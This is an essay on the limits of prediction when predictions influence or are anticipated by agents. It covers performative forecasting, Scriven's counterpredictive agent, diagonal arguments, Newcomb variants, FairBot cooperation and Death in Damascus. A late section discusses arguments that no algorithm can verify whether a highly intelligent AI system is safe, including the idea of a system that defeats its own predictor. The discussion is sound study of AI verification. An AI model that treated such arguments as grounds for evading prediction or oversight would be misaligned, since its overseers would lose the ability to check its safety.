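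If the pollster only has to get close to the number of votes, however, it matters little that votes come in whole numbers. Suppose that raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than two. Then the pollster can always find a forecast that is wrong by at most one vote, even with a million voters, because the gap between forecast and result can't jump from large and positive to large and negative when the forecast rises by one vote. The whole-number objection shows that the pollster can't always forecast the exact count or the winner, but a published forecast can still be very accurate.

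Aubert's point about mathematics is harder to answer and, read charitably, not really in dispute. Under the theorem, a correct forecast exists if people respond continuously. Whether they do is a question about people, and Grunberg and Modigliani answered it by asserting that their conditions normally hold. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) also attacks Simon, arguing that his proof depends mainly on assumptions about society rather than on the mathematics. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the 1954 results have survived several attacks on their logic, but some critics, such as Henshel in 1995, think people's responses are so rarely continuous that the results hardly ever apply.

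A crowd can respond smoothly to a forecast even if each member has a sharp threshold. If one supporter stays at home once the forecast reaches 55%, another at 55.1% and so on, turnout falls gradually as the forecast rises. If they all have the same threshold, they all stay at home at once. Rochberg reports that a review of research on American elections found no evidence that polls and early results had a large net effect, although small effects were possible. The finding dates from 1967, but it suggests that bad polling was a bigger problem for election forecasters than voters reacting to the forecasts.

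A single agent's yes-or-no choice doesn't vary smoothly with the prediction, as a crowd's overall response can. The cosmologist John D. Barrow made the general point in a 1998 letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement*, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that any prediction of Ruth's order will stay true once she hears it.

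### A market with no correct forecast

Responses can also jump because a forecast reveals information. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question for an economy in which people trade under uncertainty. He found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

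A small invented market (much simpler than Jordan's) shows how using more data can make a correct forecast impossible. The harvest is good or bad with equal probability. The forecaster knows which, but the traders don't. If the traders stay ignorant, the price is 10 after a good harvest and 12 after a bad one. If they learn which it was, they change their orders, and the price is 11 either way. The forecaster publishes a price after seeing the harvest, and the traders know the rule it follows:

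| Forecaster's rule | What the traders learn | Actual prices after a good and a bad harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Publish 10 after a good harvest and 12 after a bad one | Which harvest it was | 11 and 11 |
| Publish 11 after either harvest | Nothing | 10 and 12 |

No other rule works. If the two published prices differ at all, traders can infer the harvest from the forecast, so the actual prices are both 11 and at least one forecast is wrong. If the published prices are the same, traders learn nothing about the harvest, so the actual prices differ and at least one forecast is again wrong. The response function jumps because even a tiny difference lets traders infer the harvest. A forecaster who ignores the harvest data can still predict that the price is equally likely to be 10 or 12. This forecast is less informative, but it is statistically correct and publishing it doesn't disturb the market.

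### Calibrated forecasts without continuity

Forecasters don't need continuity if they give probabilities and accept a weaker standard of accuracy. Perdomo claims in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence them. Whether this fully answers Morgenstern depends largely on what "accurately" means.

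In one of his examples, a forecaster estimates people's risk of heart disease from facts such as age and smoking history. The estimate influences their treatment and habits, and so whether they become ill, but it doesn't change the facts it was based on. The forecaster doesn't know how people respond and can only issue estimates and see what happens. Let $x$ stand for the facts about a person, $p$ for the forecast and $y$ for the outcome, which has to lie in a bounded range such as 0 to 1. Perdomo counts the forecasts as accurate to within $\varepsilon$ if

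$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,p)\,(y-p)\big]\Big| \leq \varepsilon$$

for every test $c$ in some chosen collection. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all cases, and a test is a way of weighting those cases before averaging the errors. If a test weights everyone equally, passing it means that the average forecast matches the average outcome, which is the guarantee Perdomo attributes to the 1954 papers. Another test might count only smokers whose forecast was close to 30%. To pass it, roughly 30% of them must become ill, unless the group is so small that its errors barely affect the average. Forecasts whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies in this way are *calibrated*. None of these tests requires the forecaster to know which smokers will become ill.

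The proof starts from a seemingly harder problem, a repeated game against an opponent who sees each forecast and then picks the outcome to make it look bad. Known algorithms make the average error on every test shrink towards zero even against this opponent. The same guarantee holds for real people, so the forecaster runs such an algorithm on them for $n$ rounds and saves the forecasting rule it used in each round. For each later case, the forecaster picks one of the saved rules at random and applies it. With a hundred tests and a million rounds, one of Perdomo's bounds guarantees an error below about 0.022 on every test, with 99% probability.

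One algorithm he uses, called K29, adds up its past errors for each forecast it could give next, with more weight on cases that resemble the present one and had forecasts close to the possible one. A positive total means it has been forecasting too low in such cases, and a negative total means too high. It chooses a forecast where the total is zero, or picks 0 or 1 if there is none. Because the weights vary continuously with the forecast, the intermediate value theorem guarantees a zero whenever the total is positive at 0 and negative at 1. This is Simon's argument again, except that the continuity is in how the forecaster weights its past errors instead of in how people respond.

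### Why a probability can survive

Suppose someone modifies the two-light box so that it reads a probability for green, then flashes green if that probability is 50% or less and red if it is higher. No single probability is correct, because a forecast of 50% or less makes green certain and a higher one makes it impossible. But a predictor can toss a coin each time and enter 50% after heads and 50.1% after tails. The box then flashes green after heads and red after tails, so green comes up about half the time, close to the average forecast of about 50%.

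A definite prediction has to match each flash, and the box can prevent that. A calibrated forecast only has to match the frequency of green over many flashes with similar forecasts. That frequency can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a forecast can take intermediate values, while a definite prediction must be either green or red.

The forecasts fail some calibration tests. Anyone who checks the 50% and 50.1% forecasts separately will find that the box always flashed green after one and never after the other. This is why Perdomo's guarantee for this kind of case covers only tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and so treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. The announced 50% also falls well short of a perfect prediction, because once the coin has landed, the predictor can tell for certain which light will flash.

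Perdomo warns that calibrated forecasts can be nearly worthless. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. No single forecast is correct, but mixing 50% with a very slightly higher figure passes all the continuous tests. That mixture's average squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, is about 0.25, as bad as the worst single forecast. Always forecasting 0% would give an error of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time.

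The forecaster would never learn this from data gathered under the 50% forecasts, because the event does happen about half the time when people hear them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such resting points to echo chambers, where the forecaster hears nothing that challenges the forecast. To do better, the forecaster has to *steer*, that is, choose a forecast partly for the outcomes it causes.

A forecaster who can steer the outcome is in the same position as the waiter with a compliant Ruth. In Perdomo's example, announcing 100% would make the event happen 99% of the time, and the squared error would again be 0.01. A forecaster judged only on accuracy would have no reason to prefer one announcement to the other, even if the event were heart disease and the patients had a very strong preference.

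## Agents that work out the prediction for themselves

An agent that has the same data as a predictor may be able to do the predictor's calculation itself. If the agent then does the opposite, the prediction fails even though nobody announced it. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) uses agents of this kind to argue that some human choices are impossible to predict, even in principle and even if determinism is true. Keeping the prediction in a notebook works against the two-light box, but it doesn't answer Scriven's argument.

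### Scriven's proof

Scriven imagines a predictor that has to infer an agent's choice from some body of data, which includes any laws it relies on. He makes three assumptions about the agent:

1. It chooses rationally between two or more acts, and it could perform any of them.
2. It wants to falsify any prediction of its choice, and it wants this more than it cares which act it performs.
3. It knows the predictor's data, and it can calculate what they imply about its choice before it has to choose.

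Suppose the data imply that the agent will take one box, and that this prediction is true. The agent works this out in time, by the third assumption, so it knows what the predictor will conclude. It then takes both boxes instead, by the second assumption. The prediction is therefore false, which contradicts what we supposed. Scriven concludes that the data imply either a false prediction or none at all. He adds that the agent could be a computer, since a programmer can easily program it to try to defy predictions.

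He accepts some exceptions. The predictor may succeed if the agent is wrong about what data it has. One agent also can't prove every predictor wrong, because with $n$ possible acts it can falsify at most $n-1$ different predictions. If one predictor says "one box" and another says "both", one of them will be right.

Scriven expected critics to say that nobody could act against a prediction based on complete knowledge of them, so he proposed an experiment on himself. A predictor guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. An all-knowing predictor would also have to say "left" or "right", so each guess has a one in two chance of matching what that predictor would have said. After ten rounds, he has defied every guess, and the chance that none of them matched is only 1 in 1,024. This is good evidence that he can defy a prediction he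 hears, but it doesn't show that he could have calculated the prediction in time, which the third assumption requires.

In a deterministic world, complete and true data imply a true prediction, whether or not anyone works it out. Scriven's proof implies that such data can't do this, so no agent can satisfy all three of the proof's assumptions when the predictor has complete data. A counterpredictive agent can certainly satisfy the first two, which suggests that it fails the third because it can't always finish the calculation.

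### Which of them can finish

Lewis and Richardson made this objection in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) by considering how much calculation the predictor and the agent each have to do. The predictor's failure matters only if it had enough computing power to finish its calculation, because otherwise a better predictor might have succeeded. The agent also has to finish, or it won't know which prediction to defy. Scriven's argument therefore needs what they call the Compatibility Premise, that both can do enough calculation to finish when facing each other.

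Suppose the predictor simulates the agent, which takes 10 steps more than the agent itself takes. The agent simulates the predictor, which takes 10 steps more than the predictor takes. If $P$ and $A$ are the numbers of steps they take, both can finish only if

$$P \geq A + 10 \quad \text{and} \quad A \geq P + 10.$$

Together these give $P \geq P + 20$, which is false for every number. With fixed limits on their steps, one of three things happens:

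| Predictor's limit | Agent's limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | The agent runs out of steps and falls back on some default choice. The predictor simulates all 500 steps and predicts it correctly. |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | The predictor runs out of steps and has to guess. The agent simulates it, finds out the guess and does the opposite. |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither finishes. The predictor guesses, the agent makes its default choice, and the guess may be right or wrong. |

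Finding a shortcut wouldn't help the predictor, because the agent could run the same shortcut and defy the result in fewer steps. Reversing the answer wouldn't help either, because the agent defies the final prediction.

Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept the Compatibility Premise, and they think that its leading to Scriven's conclusion is a reason to reject it. A supporter of Scriven might call that question-begging, but there is a more direct argument against the premise. The predictor and the agent can't both succeed, because a predictor that has perfect data and finishes a faultless calculation gets the right answer, and an agent that finishes copying the calculation makes that answer wrong.

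Scriven could instead suppose that the agent has no limit on how long it can calculate and puts off its choice for as long as the calculation takes. It would then outlast every predictor with a limit. But if the predictor has no limit either, neither ever stops, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

In "Scriven on Human Unpredictability", David Lewis and Jane Richardson accept that for every possible predictor, some possible agent defeats it. They reject Scriven's stronger claim that some possible agent defeats every possible predictor, because any agent with a limit on how much it can calculate is predictable by something with a higher limit.

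### The halting problem

Computer scientists have a famous result that looks like Scriven's. The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose someone claims to have written one, called `halts`. We can use it to write another program:

```
contrary(text):
    if halts(text, text): loop forever
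    else: stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` outputs that it will stop, and it stops if `halts` outputs that it will loop forever. So `halts` is wrong in both cases, and if it never produces an output, it hasn't solved the problem.

The same *diagonal argument*, which Legg's proof also uses, works for predicting choices:

```
defy(text):
    if predict(text, text) = "one box": return "both boxes"
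    else: return "one box"
```

When `defy` runs on its own text, `predict` either gives the wrong answer or never gives one. So no single program gives the right answer about every program. But a different program can still predict `defy`. If `predict` answers "one box", a second predictor can run `predict` and correctly answer "both boxes". This works because `defy` calls only the first predictor. Someone could write a new version of `defy` that calls the second, but a third predictor would be right about that version.

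Scriven compared his result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which he described as showing that systems of a certain kind always leave some formula unprovable, however much anyone strengthens them. He thought that each increase in knowledge about an agent would likewise make some new prediction impossible. The comparison supports only the claim that every predictor fails on some agent, not that a single agent defeats every predictor, just as Gödel's theorem doesn't produce a formula that is unprovable in every system.

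A full run of the agent's program gives the right answer for *every* program that eventually chooses. If `defy` consults a predictor that works this way, the predictor runs `defy`, which consults the predictor again, and so on without end, so `defy` never chooses and there is nothing to predict. Turing's result means that no program can identify all the agents that will never choose, not that some choices are beyond simulation. (Legg's predictors failed on some sequences of choices because they saw only the earlier choices, not the program that produced them.)

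### Agents with a deadline

An agent facing Newcomb's boxes has limited time to choose. Suppose it can take at most a million steps and gets both boxes if it hasn't chosen by then. The predictor runs the agent's program for a million steps and reports its choice, or "both" if it hasn't made one. This procedure finishes for any program, so the halting problem doesn't arise.

The diagonal argument still sets a minimum on how many steps the predictor needs. Suppose a predictor could correctly predict every agent with a million-step limit in 900,000 steps. Then `defy` could run that predictor and reverse the answer within the million-step limit, making the prediction wrong. So a predictor that is right about all such agents needs about a million steps or more in the worst case.

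The *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, makes this more general. Roughly, it states that for any reasonable time limit $T$, some yes-or-no questions are too hard to answer within $T$ steps but can be answered with slightly more. One such question is what a given program would output if someone stopped it after $T$ steps, which is just what a predictor needs to know about an agent with a deadline. On a standard model of a computer, the predictor needs no more than about

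$$c \, T \log T$$

steps, where $c$ depends on the agent's program but not on $T$. For a million steps, $\log_2 T$ is about 20, so the predictor might need 20 million steps times $c$. Aaronson's remark that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob rests on this kind of bound.

The theorem is about how the number of steps grows as inputs get longer, so it doesn't give an exact minimum for one person in front of two boxes. It also doesn't rule out shortcuts for particular agents. For example, a program that does a million irrelevant calculations and then always takes both boxes is easy to predict from its last line.

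### When the agent is the stronger calculator

In the problem called *Agent Simulates Predictor*, Newcomb's agent has more computing power than the predictor. It can simulate the predictor's whole calculation and find out what is in the opaque box before choosing. It wants only money and isn't counterpredictive, so it takes both boxes whatever it finds, getting $1,001,000 if the opaque box is full and $1,000 if it is empty. The predictor can't match the agent's calculations, but it can tell from the agent's program that the agent will take both boxes either way. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent's extra computing power costs it nearly $1 million.

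*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* analyzes two formal versions of the problem and credits Vladimir Slepnev with an earlier model. The agent and the predictor both reason by searching for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and has no limit on proof length. The other uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and considers only proofs up to some large length $N$. ZFC is the stronger system and can prove that everything PA proves is true.

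The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000. If it finds none, it looks for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It performs the act in the first proof it finds. The predictor fills the box if it proves that the agent will take one box.

| Agent's proofs | Predictor's proofs | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, up to length $N$ | PA, any length | One box | $1,000,000 |
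| PA, any length | ZFC, up to length $N$ | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent can prove that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. So it can prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, and it finds no proof of anything better. In the second, the predictor's search is limited, so the agent can prove the result of that search by going through it step by step. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,001,000, and if it's empty, that taking both leads to $1,000. The predictor knows in advance that the agent will reason this way.

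The prediction is correct both times. An agent that can work out the prediction defeats the predictor only if it also does the opposite, and an agent that wants only money has no reason to.

### Predicting by proof

The second predictor proved something about the result of the agent's unlimited search without simulating the search. Proof also avoids a problem that arises when two programs try to predict each other by simulation. Each run starts another run, and neither program finishes.

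Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once and can read each other's code. An older solution was a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies of this program cooperate without predicting anything, but each would defect against a program that does the same thing with slightly different code. Barasz and colleagues instead analyse FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

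Two outcomes look consistent when two FairBots play each other. Either each finds a proof that the other cooperates and both cooperate, or neither finds one and both defect. *Löb's theorem* determines which happens. If $\Box P$ means "PA proves $P$", the theorem states that whenever PA proves $\Box P \to P$ (if $P$ is provable, then it's true), PA also proves $P$.

This result seems surprising, but its proof is short. The proof uses a sentence $L$ that means "if $L$ is provable, then $P$". Logicians can construct $L$ in much the same way as programmers write a program that uses its own text.

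1. If $L$ is provable, then PA also proves "if $L$ is provable, then $P$", because that's what $L$ means.
2. If $L$ is provable, then PA also proves that $L$ is provable, because checking a proof is a finite calculation.
3. So if $L$ is provable, $P$ is provable.
4. We assumed that PA proves $\Box P \to P$. So if $L$ is provable, then $P$.
5. But step 4 is the sentence $L$. We have just proved $L$, so $L$ is provable, and $P$ follows.

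PA can carry out all this reasoning itself, so it proves $P$.

Now let $A$ be the claim that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and $B$ the claim that the second cooperates with the first. From the programs' code, PA proves that

$$\Box A \to B \quad \text{and} \quad \Box B \to A.$$

If "$A$ and $B$" is provable, then $A$ and $B$ are each provable, so both are true. PA therefore proves

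$$\Box(A \text{ and } B) \to (A \text{ and } B),$$

and by Löb's theorem it proves "$A$ and $B$". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate. Each has correctly predicted a program that was trying to predict it, without running that program. The symmetry between cooperating and defecting breaks because FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation and defects only if it doesn't find one.

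A real program can't search forever, so Barasz and colleagues describe a version that checks only proofs up to some length. It cooperates with itself if the limit is large enough. This result depends on a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) develops one for agents with limited computing power.

FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof that such a program cooperates. But PA can't prove that FairBot defects here. To do so, PA would have to prove that it contains no proof of the false claim that the program cooperates. That would mean proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed it can't do. Adding the axiom that PA is consistent makes the proof possible. A predictor may therefore need stronger axioms than the agent, just as it may need more steps.

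Proof helps predict a counterpredictive agent only if the predictor has more resources than the agent does. Suppose an agent checks every PA proof of up to a million symbols, looking for one that settles what it will do. If it finds one, it does the opposite, and otherwise it takes one box. Assuming that PA proves only truths, there is no such proof to find, so the agent takes one box. This argument is only a few sentences long, but it relies on that assumption about PA. There is also a proof in PA that the agent takes one box, which lists every step of the search, but it is longer than a million symbols.

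### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a limit on prediction that more computing power can't remove. Let $U$ be the set of all possible histories of the universe. Each history determines how a computer is set up and what answer it gives, so both can be written as functions on $U$. An *inference device* is a pair of such functions. The function $X$ gives the device's setup, including the question it has to answer, and $Y$ gives its conclusion, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no.

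Let $\Gamma$ be anything we might want to know about the history, such as how many boxes an agent takes. The device *infers* $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?" In symbols, there must be some $x$ such that in every history where $X = x$,

$$Y = 1 \text{ if and only if } \Gamma = \gamma.$$

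Wolpert proved that for every device, there is some two-valued $\Gamma$ that it can't infer. The proof sets $\Gamma = -Y$, the opposite of the device's conclusion $Y$. To correctly answer whether $\Gamma = 1$, the device would need $Y = \Gamma = -Y$, which is impossible whether $Y$ is 1 or −1.

Ismael's question about the screen can also be asked about the future. Suppose a computer in a deterministic, classical universe has to answer a yes-or-no question at noon. All the states in which its display says "yes" at noon lead to a certain set of states at one o'clock. The question is whether the universe will be outside that set at one o'clock. Either answer will be wrong, because the universe will be inside the set if the computer answers "yes" and outside it if the computer answers "no".

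The theorem assumes that the device is part of the history it has to describe, that it has to answer questions about anything in that history, and that its setup has to guarantee the right answer. So it doesn't apply to an external predictor. It doesn't assume chaos, chance or a limit on memory. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, adds that it would hold even if devices could solve problems no ordinary computer can solve and send signals faster than light. The device's conclusion would still be wrong even if its program contained the right answer beforehand.

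Wolpert says that "in a limited sense" the theorem shows Laplace was wrong. The limit matters because, although every device fails to infer something, he also proves that for any $\Gamma$ there is a device that infers it. Neither result settles whether anyone could build a perfect predictor of Newcomb's agent. A device in this mathematics is any pair of functions of the right kind, so proving that one exists doesn't show that it could be built. A device is sure to fail on the agent's choice if that choice is always the opposite of the device's conclusion, but most agents have no way to arrange that.

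Wolpert also proves that no two devices can *strongly* infer each other. To strongly infer another device, a device must be able to answer any question about the other's conclusion while also fixing the other's setup. The two FairBots are consistent with this result because each answers one question about the other, and neither controls the other's setup.

### Whether free will makes agents unpredictable

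In *Uncomputability and free will*, Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) use the diagonal argument to claim that no algorithm can predict in general how an agent will behave. They conclude that free will is a process no computer can carry out and that it lies outside the physical world.

They begin, much as Takács does, with an agent that can falsify any prediction it believes about itself, including an updated one. A prediction is certain to hold only if the agent disbelieves it, but then the agent disbelieves something true, which they regard as inconsistent. This problem doesn't arise when the prediction is hidden from the agent, since an agent isn't inconsistent for failing to believe something it has never heard.

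They then suppose that a program $\mathcal{A}$ predicts whether any agent will choose 0 or 1, and construct an agent $\mathcal{R}$ that runs $\mathcal{A}$ and does the opposite of what it predicts. They conclude that $\mathcal{A}$ must run forever when predicting what $\mathcal{R}$ does with $\mathcal{R}$'s own text as input. This is correct if $\mathcal{A}$ never gives a wrong answer, but then $\mathcal{R}$ waits forever for $\mathcal{A}$ and never makes the choice that was supposed to be unpredictable.

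They also offer a proof based on the halting problem, but it needs a correction. It uses a program that outputs 0 if some other program halts and 1 if it doesn't. In general nobody can write such a program, because it would itself solve the halting problem. They could instead use a program that outputs 0 after the other program halts and otherwise runs forever. A predictor that could always tell whether this program will output 0 would solve the halting problem, so no such predictor exists. But this proof, too, depends on programs that might run forever, so it doesn't apply to an agent with a deadline.

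The phrase "in general" leaves the order of "every" and "some" unclear. Nayakar and Srikanth show that no algorithm can always give an answer and predict every agent correctly. To conclude that a free agent does something uncomputable, they would need a single agent that every algorithm fails to predict. Their own $\mathcal{R}$ isn't one, since it is an ordinary computer program. If a program can act contrary to predictions, an agent's ability to do so isn't evidence of anything outside physics.

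### Whether intelligent systems can be predicted

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote *Pessimism about AI Safety* for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The essay draws a conclusion about artificial intelligence (AI) from the limits of self-prediction. It first discusses a 2021 argument by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program is safe to run. A program could simulate another program and start harming people if the other one halts, so a safety test that worked for every program would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

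Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get the order of "every" and "some" right here. They point out that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, and yet engineers build reliable calculators. A test could still work for many AI systems even if no test works for all of them. So they offer another argument, which is meant to apply to a single highly intelligent system:

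1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates.
2. If an algorithm could predict whether a sufficiently intelligent system will behave safely, the system could run the algorithm on itself and predict the relevant results of its deliberation.
3. So there is no such algorithm.

This would be the stronger kind of result, since there would be one system that no predictor could predict. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which turns a limit on what the *system* can predict into a limit on what anyone can predict. That premise relies on the further claim that the algorithm must be simpler than the system, so that the system can use it.

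"Simpler" could mean that the algorithm has a shorter text or takes fewer steps. A very short program can run for a very long time, so Lewis and Richardson's point applies here. If the predictor takes more steps than the system has time for, the system can't use it, and the argument fails. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an outside observer might predict what someone will have for dinner from the state of their brain, and that this would take far more calculation than the person's own deliberation.

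They consider allowing a safety algorithm that is more complex than the system it tests, but worry that it might itself be generally intelligent and so need another algorithm to predict it, and so on. This is a serious concern about testing a dangerous AI by simulating it in full, because the simulation could be dangerous too. That danger is a reason not to run the predictor, but the predictor could still be accurate.

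They defend the first premise as intuitively plausible, and say they have no argument for it from first principles. The premise is plausible for the exact outcome of a difficult decision, but a safety test requires much less information. Suppose a program deliberates about how many boxes of paper to order, and its last line replaces any number above 100 with 100. A short proof shows that it will never order more than 100. The program can read this proof before it starts deliberating and be certain of the limit, even though it can't yet predict the number. So a system can know in advance that its behaviour will stay within some limit, although this doesn't make advanced AI systems easy to predict, because they rarely have such a convenient last line.

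The argument also concerns only certainty. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that people often predict their own decisions with high probability, as when someone is fairly confident they won't have ice cream for dinner. But because human extinction is possible, they want predictions with a proven margin of error, and they know of no reliable way to get these for the kinds of systems likely to become generally intelligent. The lack of a known method is probably their best reason for pessimism, and it would be just as worrying if AI systems could predict themselves perfectly.

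## Agents whose beliefs about their own choice change as they deliberate

An agent that can't calculate the prediction may still be able to guess it by watching itself. If it notices that it is leaning towards an act and believes the predictor is accurate, it has evidence that the predictor forecast that act. Sometimes this evidence makes a different act look better. The agent then starts to lean towards the other act, which gives it new evidence about the forecast, so its beliefs keep changing even though nobody has told it anything.

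### Death in Damascus

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) brought the standard example into decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him it will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there because its appointment book listed him for Aleppo. Death wrote the book weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if he is in the city it lists.

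Suppose the man knows about the book but hasn't read it. The more confident he is that he will go to Aleppo, the more he expects Death to be there, and the better Damascus looks. If he settles on Damascus, Aleppo looks better. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls the traditional solutions to such problems unstable for this reason.

The instability affects agents that follow *causal decision theory*, on which an agent should judge each act by its expected effects. Going to Aleppo has no effect on where Death is, so the agent evaluates both cities using its current opinion about where Death is. Suppose surviving is worth 10 to the agent, dying is worth 0, and going to Damascus costs 1. The agent is sure that the prediction matches its choice. So if $q$ is its confidence that it will go to Aleppo, $q$ is also its confidence that Death is waiting there, and the two cities are worth

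$$\text{Aleppo} = 10(1-q), \qquad \text{Damascus} = 10q - 1.$$

These are equal at $q = 0.55$. Now suppose that at each step of its deliberation, the agent subtracts Damascus's value from Aleppo's, multiplies the difference by 0.02 and adds the result to $q$. If it starts out 90% confident that it will go to Aleppo, its deliberation goes like this:

| Step | Confidence in going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
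|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.676 | 3.24 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 0.626 | 3.74 | 5.26 |
| Limit | 0.55 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Each step removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.55, so the agent gets closer and closer without arriving.

The agent values each city at about 4.5, even though it is sure that Death will be wherever it goes, because it is estimating how well it would do if it went to that city while Death stayed put. An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* instead values each city by what it would expect if it learned that it had gone there. It expects to die in either city, so Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus −1, and it goes to Aleppo without wavering.

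A causal decision theorist doesn't waver in Newcomb's problem. As the agent becomes more inclined to take both boxes, it becomes more confident that the opaque box is empty, but taking both is still worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box.

### What the predictor has to know

The agent can't see the prediction in Death's appointment book, so Death can calculate the agent's whole sequence of beliefs in advance, without redoing the calculation each time $q$ changes.

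To predict the city from this sequence, Death also has to know how the agent finally decides, because two agents with the same beliefs at every step could still go to different cities. In the table, Damascus looks better at every step, so an agent that picks the better-looking city when time runs out goes to Damascus. But $q$ never falls below 0.55, so an agent that goes wherever it thinks it is more likely to go ends up in Aleppo.

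The stopping time can matter just as much. If the agent multiplies the difference by 0.1 instead of 0.02, $q$ goes 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 and so on forever. An agent that picks whichever city looks better when it stops will go to Damascus after an even number of steps and to Aleppo after an odd number.

With a multiplier of 0.05, $q$ reaches 0.55 in one step and stays there. The cities are now tied, so Death needs to know how the agent breaks ties, perhaps by choosing whichever city comes first in the alphabet. Rounding can also make a difference. An agent that uses the original multiplier of 0.02 but rounds $q$ to two decimal places after each step gets stuck at 0.56, where Damascus is still slightly better, so it never faces a tie.

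If the agent's starting confidence, step rule, stopping time and tie-breaking rule are all deterministic, a predictor that knows them can find out what the agent will choose by running just one simulation.

### Choosing at random

An agent can guard against prediction by letting a random device choose, as Holmes does in von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution. No predictor can be perfect if it must commit to a prediction before a truly random device gives its result.

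The device has to be truly random. Computers usually produce their "random" numbers from a fixed formula and a starting value, and a predictor that knows both can calculate the numbers in advance.

A random device is valuable to the man in Damascus. If Death knows the probabilities and waits in the city the man is more likely to choose, then by tossing a fair coin the man survives half the time and gets 4.5 on average, after travel costs. Without the coin, a perfect predictor would always find him, and he would get 0 in Aleppo or −1 in Damascus.

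The agent's deliberation was heading toward a confidence of 0.55 that it would choose Aleppo, the level at which an agent *without* a device has no preference between the cities. This is not the best probability for an agent with a device to use. If the agent set its device to choose Aleppo 55% of the time, Death would wait in Aleppo, and the agent would survive only 45% of the time, for an average of 4.05.

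### Deliberating towards an equilibrium

The step rule in the example is a simple case of *deliberational dynamics*, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. According to Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, the agent starts undecided, with some degree of confidence that it will choose each option. It calculates how good each option is, becomes more confident that it will choose the options that beat the status quo, and repeats this with its new beliefs. The status quo is the average value of the options, weighted by the agent's confidence that it will choose each one. At the start of the table that average is 1.7, so the agent becomes more confident that it will go to Damascus, which is worth 8.

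In many decisions, the agent's confidence that it will choose one option rises until it is nearly 1. In Death in Damascus, its confidence instead settles between 0 and 1, at an *equilibrium*, where applying its own rule no longer changes that confidence.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) uses Skyrms's idea to repair causal decision theory. In his example, Johnny has a button that kills all psychopaths. Johnny values pushing it at 10 if he isn't a psychopath and at −100 if he is, since he would die too. He values not pushing at 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but that the chance is 90% if he pushes and zero if he doesn't.

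At first, pushing is worth $0.01 \times (-100) + 0.99 \times 10 = 8.9$, so he decides to push. Once he is sure that he will push, he is 90% confident that he's a psychopath, and pushing is worth −89, so he regrets his decision before he has acted. If he decides not to push, he becomes sure that he isn't a psychopath, and pushing is worth 10, so he regrets that decision too.

Arntzenius's solution is for Johnny to change his confidence gradually until it reaches an equilibrium. If $p$ is his confidence that he will push, his confidence that he is a psychopath is $0.9p$, and pushing is worth

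$$0.9p \times (-100) + (1 - 0.9p) \times 10 = 10 - 99p.$$

This equals zero, the value of not pushing, when $p = 10/99$, or about 10%. (Arntzenius prints −80 instead of −89 and 10/110 instead of 10/99, but these figures don't follow from his assumptions.)

Game theorists call a plan to perform different acts with certain probabilities a *mixed decision*. Arntzenius tentatively treats a mixed decision as only the agent's confidence in each act when it finishes deliberating. He doesn't want to assume that the agent has a randomizing device, because people rarely have one, and because having one would change the problem by making each setting of the device another act to choose from.

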